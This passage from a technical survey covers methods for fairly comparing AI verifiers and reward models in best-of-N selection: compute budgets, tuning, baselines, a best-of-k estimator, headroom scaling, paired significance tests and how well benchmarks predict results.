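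Labels from rollouts take computation instead of human work. If a solution has ten equally long steps and a model writes eight continuations after each one, the continuations contain as many tokens as 36 complete solutions. The same computation could produce 36 more solutions for training an outcome model, each labelled by its final answer. A comparison on the same set of solutions therefore ignores a large difference in computation. With human labels, step and outcome labelling can take about the same amount of work if annotators stop at the first mistake.

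These definitions normally exclude pretraining. If a 1.5B and a 14B model were pretrained on the same text, the larger one used about nine times as much computation before verifier training began. A developer who downloads both models for free can reasonably ignore this difference, but is then comparing two available starting points.

### Tuning at every size

Training every model with the same learning rate or number of passes through the data can accidentally favor one size. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 18 combinations of starting model and data. Developers usually make only one pass to avoid overfitting, but the best reward model for 8 of the combinations had made two, so limiting every model to one pass would have put those eight at a disadvantage.

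Venkatkrishna and colleagues list one learning rate per training method for all model sizes. They chose the reward format in trials with 7B models and the limit on correct checks per list in trials with 14B models, then used both choices at all three sizes. The 1.5B verifiers might have done better with settings tuned for their size.

Singhi and colleagues tried three learning rates for their fine-tuned verifiers and kept the one that did best on a held-out tenth of the training problems. A comparison across sizes should repeat this search at each size, with the same number of trials and without using the test problems. It should also count every trial toward the training budget, since three full-length trials use three times the compute of one.

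### Lifetime cost

A verifier that serves many users can soon use more computation on the job than it did in training. To score N solutions of L tokens each, a discriminative verifier needs 2PNL operations per problem. After Q problems its total cost is

6PD + 2PNLQ

The second part exceeds the first when Q > 3D / (NL). P cancels out, so this threshold doesn't depend on the verifier's size. With D = 1 billion training tokens, N = 32 and L = 2,000, the threshold is about 47,000 problems, which a service that receives one problem per second would reach in 13 hours.

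Generative verifiers reach this point sooner. If the verifier reads each solution once and also writes four checks of 1,500 tokens each, it processes 8,000 tokens per solution instead of 2,000 and reaches this point after about 12,000 problems.

Suppose a developer trains a 14B discriminative verifier on 1 billion tokens and a 1.5B one on 9.3 billion, so that both take 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. After a million problems, the larger one has used 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in total and the smaller one 2.8 × 10²⁰, a ratio of almost seven. Comparing verifiers at equal training budgets is reasonable if they will be used only lightly. In a busy service, inference compute matters much more, and training a small verifier for longer can reduce total compute.

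### Choosing candidates and baselines

All the verifiers in a comparison should choose from the same stored candidates. Otherwise one may do better because its candidates happened to include more correct solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built the JETTS benchmark this way. For each question, they stored ten responses from each of up to eight generators (6.7 to 72 billion parameters) and had ten language-model judges (7 to 70 billion parameters) choose among them.

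A fair comparison needs several generators and subjects because a verifier's value depends on both. On JETTS mathematics problems, judges helped more the larger they were relative to the generator. Using judges about a tenth of the generator's size gave worse results on average than taking the generator's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In programming, relative size made no difference, and judges made results worse on average at every relative size.

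Comparisons should also cover a range of N, since two verifiers that tie at N = 2 can differ widely in accuracy at N = 32. The same plot should show oracle accuracy and majority voting. In JETTS, only two of the ten judges, both with 70B parameters, clearly beat majority voting on GSM8K, and only when the generator was fairly weak. Without the voting line, more of the judges would have looked useful.

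Another baseline is a generator that uses the extra tokens itself. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) studied a system that decides whether a 4B model should re-check its single answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model solved 59.0% of MATH-500 problems on its own and 76.3% with selective re-checking. But many of the failures without re-checking were answers that the limit had cut off. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and no re-checking, the model solved 76.0% and used 28% fewer tokens in total than with selective re-checking at the lower limit.

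The same experiments show why token limits are a poor measure of compute. On GSM8K, doubling the limit lowered average use from 1,180 tokens to 1,157, because fewer answers were cut off and needed an extra call to finish. Two verifiers with the same thinking budget can also generate very different numbers of tokens, so a comparison should report how many each one used.

Finally, the training and test sets should have no problems in common. Separating the solutions is not enough, because a verifier trained on one solution to a problem can memorize the answer and look for it in the others. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts in their benchmark against twenty widely used evaluations, including those they later used to measure best-of-N selection. Venkatkrishna and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen some of the test problems in pretraining.

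### Estimating accuracy at every N

An experimenter could measure best-of-4 accuracy by drawing four candidates per problem, but the result would depend on which four came up. A pool of n candidates gives a steadier estimate, because a simple formula averages over every possible group of k. Sort the pool from the highest score to the lowest, and let αᵢ be 1 if the candidate in position i is correct and 0 if it is not. The estimate is

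best-of-k = Σ C(n − i, k − 1) αᵢ / C(n, k)

where i runs from 1 to n − k + 1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The candidate in position i is selected whenever the other k − 1 members of the group all come from the n − i candidates below it, which happens in C(n − i, k − 1) groups.

In the pencil problem, the pool has eight candidates. The top-scoring one is wrong, the next two are correct and the other five are wrong. For k = 4 there are 70 possible groups. The top candidate is selected in 35 of them, the second in 20 and the third in 10, so the estimate is (20 + 10) / 70, or 0.43. The same pool gives 0.25 for k = 1, 0.39 for k = 2, 0.45 for k = 3, 0.25 for k = 6 and 0 for k = 8. One scored pool is therefore enough to estimate accuracy for every k up to eight. Here the estimate rises and then falls, because larger groups are more likely to include the top-scoring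 wrong answer.

The estimate is unbiased if the pool consists of independent draws, meaning it would be right on average over many pools. It can still be noisy when k is close to n. At k = n there is only one group, so there is nothing to average. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest k of interest.

Comparisons need a rule for ordering candidates with tied scores, because the order can change the best-of-k estimate. *V-STaR* (2024) illustrates the formula with ten candidates and k = 4, where one correct and one incorrect candidate both score 0.2. The estimate is 143/210, or 0.68, with the incorrect candidate listed first, as in the paper, and 0.71 with the correct one first. Breaking the tie at random gives an expected estimate of 0.70, the average of the two.

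Ties matter much more for judges that give whole-number ratings. In JETTS, judges that rated responses from 1 to 5 often gave several the top mark, so selection could range from very poor to almost perfect depending on which of the tied responses the system returned.

The formula also assumes that a candidate's score does not depend on the other candidates. For a tournament, or a verifier that reads all the candidates at once, the experimenter has to draw groups of each size and run the verifier on them.

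### Scaling by headroom

The same gain in points can be a large or a small part of what was possible. Headroom scaling expresses a verifier's accuracy as a share of the distance between a random pick and a perfect selector:

headroom captured = (selection accuracy − random pick) / (oracle accuracy − random pick)

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested their 21 verifiers on 1,055 programming problems, with 16 solutions to each from a 7B generator. The possible range of accuracy was narrow, from 15.63% for a random pick to 26.16% for a perfect selector. The verifiers scored between 16.59% and 24.83%, so the worst captured 9% of this headroom and the best 87%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them, with the share of headroom in parentheses.

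| Training method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short analysis | 16.6 (9%) | 18.8 (30%) | 18.6 (28%) |
| Right verdicts only | 18.3 (25%) | 22.0 (60%) | 23.3 (73%) |
| Offline | 18.4 (26%) | 22.8 (68%) | 23.8 (77%) |
| Full recipe, 16k budget | 19.9 (41%) | 22.8 (68%) | 24.8 (87%) |

The two 7B verifiers at 68% differ by one problem, although the full recipe scored nine points higher than offline training in the main *Aletheia* tests.

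Shares of headroom are comparable only between studies that use the same starting point and ceiling. If the ceiling were 100% instead of oracle accuracy, the best verifier would appear to have captured only 11% of the possible improvement, because the generator failed all 16 attempts on three quarters of the problems. JETTS uses oracle accuracy as the ceiling but the greedy answer as the starting point. On that scale, the best judge scored 0.18 and a random pick scored −0.19, since greedy answers are usually better than sampled ones. If the scale started from a random pick instead, the same judge would score about 0.31.

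Rescaling the scores does not make small differences more informative. The headroom in the *Aletheia* test is 111 problems, so one problem is worth almost one percentage point on the new scale.

### Paired tests

The best verifier in that test solved 262 problems and the offline 14B verifier solved 251, a difference of 1.0 point. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, which mostly reflects which problems happened to be in the test set. Both verifiers were tested on the same problems, so these margins don't show how uncertain the difference is.

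McNemar's test makes use of this by counting only the problems where exactly one verifier was right. If neither verifier is better, each of these problems is equally likely to favor either one. Suppose there are 25 such problems, and the first verifier got 18 right and the second got the other 7. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the lead is probably real. If there were 91 such problems, split 51 to 40, the lead would still be 11, but chance would produce one at least that large about 30% of the time.

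Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared pairs of verifiers using McNemar's test and found 37 significant differences at the 5% level and 25 at the 1% level. The stricter level is useful when there are many comparisons. Twenty-one verifiers form 210 pairs, so even if all the verifiers were equally good, about ten pairs would differ at the 5% level by chance.

A paired bootstrap also gives a margin of error for the difference. It repeatedly draws a new test set from the original problems, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. Dip and colleagues used it to compare selective re-checking with the longer token limit on GSM8K and found a difference of −0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −0.91 to 0.80.

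With either method, the unit of analysis should be the problem rather than the individual judgment. The hard test set in *Aletheia* has 3,000 lists of programs but only 137 problems. *Aletheia* reports margins of error of less than one point, calculated as if the lists were independent. Lists for the same problem are likely to be similarly difficult, so the true margins are probably wider.

### Benchmarks as predictors of selection accuracy

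Running best-of-N selection for every verifier takes a lot of compute, so developers often rely on reward model benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four.

Malik and colleagues compared these scores with selection accuracy for 113 reward models. Each model chose among 16 responses from one 8B generator on seven other tests, including GSM8K, MATH and a set of programming problems. The correlation between benchmark score and average selection accuracy was 0.87, which is high enough to draw up a shortlist but leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Because the models varied widely in quality, the correlation is little help in choosing between two similar ones. With only one generator tested, it is also little help in predicting whether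 the order would hold with another.

Larger models also tend to do better on both measures, which raises any correlation calculated across sizes. Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore also ranked verifiers within each size. Accuracy in the main *Aletheia* tests correctly ordered 35 of the 37 pairs of verifiers that clearly differed. RM-Bench, a general benchmark that uses pairs of responses, correctly ordered 34. A benchmark for code reward models, which covers several kinds of coding task that the verifiers had not been trained on, correctly ordered 29.

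A benchmark can also hide the effect of size. On the original RewardBench, the 8B and 70B versions of the Skywork-Critic judge scored only four points apart. In JETTS, the 8B version closed 4% of the gap between the greedy answer and the oracle, while the 70B version closed 18%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the way RewardBench pairs responses from different generators, which lets a judge pick the better one by its style. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates usually come from one generator, so the judge can't use this shortcut.

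Leaderboard scores don't separate the effects of model size and training. On *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues' own reward models, built on Llama 3.1, scored 72.8 at 8B and 76.1 at 70B. Another developer, Skywork, built a reward model on the same 8B Llama model, and it scored 84.1.

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results less well where people disagree about what is good. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and best-of-N results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two earlier benchmarks of this kind. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

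Scores that predict how well a reward model does at best-of-N selection may also fail to predict how useful it is for training a generator. When Malik and colleagues trained a generator with 17 of their reward models, moderately good and very good ones gave similar results, and some high-scoring ones gave poor results because they came from a different starting model than the generator. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between original RewardBench scores and training results among the top models.

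Another approach predicts the benefit of selection from the generator's answers alone. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, a conference paper first released in June 2026, studied 56 combinations of generator, training method and subject. For each one they sampled 64 answers to each of 200 problems at three levels of randomness and calculated four statistics:

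- how much the share of the most common answer varies from problem to problem
- how widely answers to a typical problem are spread
- how much the length of the solutions varies
- how early the first correct answer appears

A linear formula based on these statistics ranked the combinations by their gain from best-of-64 selection with a rank correlation of 0.90. Most of that correlation comes from how widely the answers are spread, since the average spread alone reached 0.889 on a subset of 50 combinations, compared with 0.890 for the full formula. An earlier version with 18 statistics failed when Zhang and Li fitted it only to mathematics and tested it on programming, where the correlation was −0.56.

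This method ranks generators, not verifiers. Zhang and Li measured the gains with one reward model, and the same predictions still reached 0.85 when they switched to another. Because the formula works almost as well for either reward model, it cannot show which of the two is better. It could, however, help an experimenter find generators that stand to gain enough from selection to reveal differences between verifiers.

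### What each design can establish

Few controlled studies go beyond about 70B parameters. Cobbe and colleagues varied the size of verifiers up to 175B, but they did so in 2021 and on school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers from GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, but used small models for their matched comparison of labels. Most later training experiments stop at 14B or 32B, so evidence about larger verifiers comes mainly from surveys of existing models.

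| Type of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | how selection accuracy follows from the generator's accuracy and the verifier's errors | how those errors change with a real verifier's size or training |
| Training experiments with equal data or updates | the effect of one design choice when the others stay fixed | whether the extra computation for a larger model would do more good elsewhere |
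| Training experiments at equal computation or cost | which of the tested verifiers to train on a given budget | which design choice made the difference, if several changed at once |
| Surveys of existing models | patterns across many models, generators and subjects, including models too large for most groups to train | the effect of size alone |
| Comparisons at equal inference cost | whether a given verifier is worth more than extra samples | the result for a better verifier, or for different hardware |
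| Reward model benchmarks | a shortlist of promising verifiers | the order of similar verifiers, or their accuracy at large N |
| Statistics of the generator's answers | which generators have most to gain from selection | which verifier to use |
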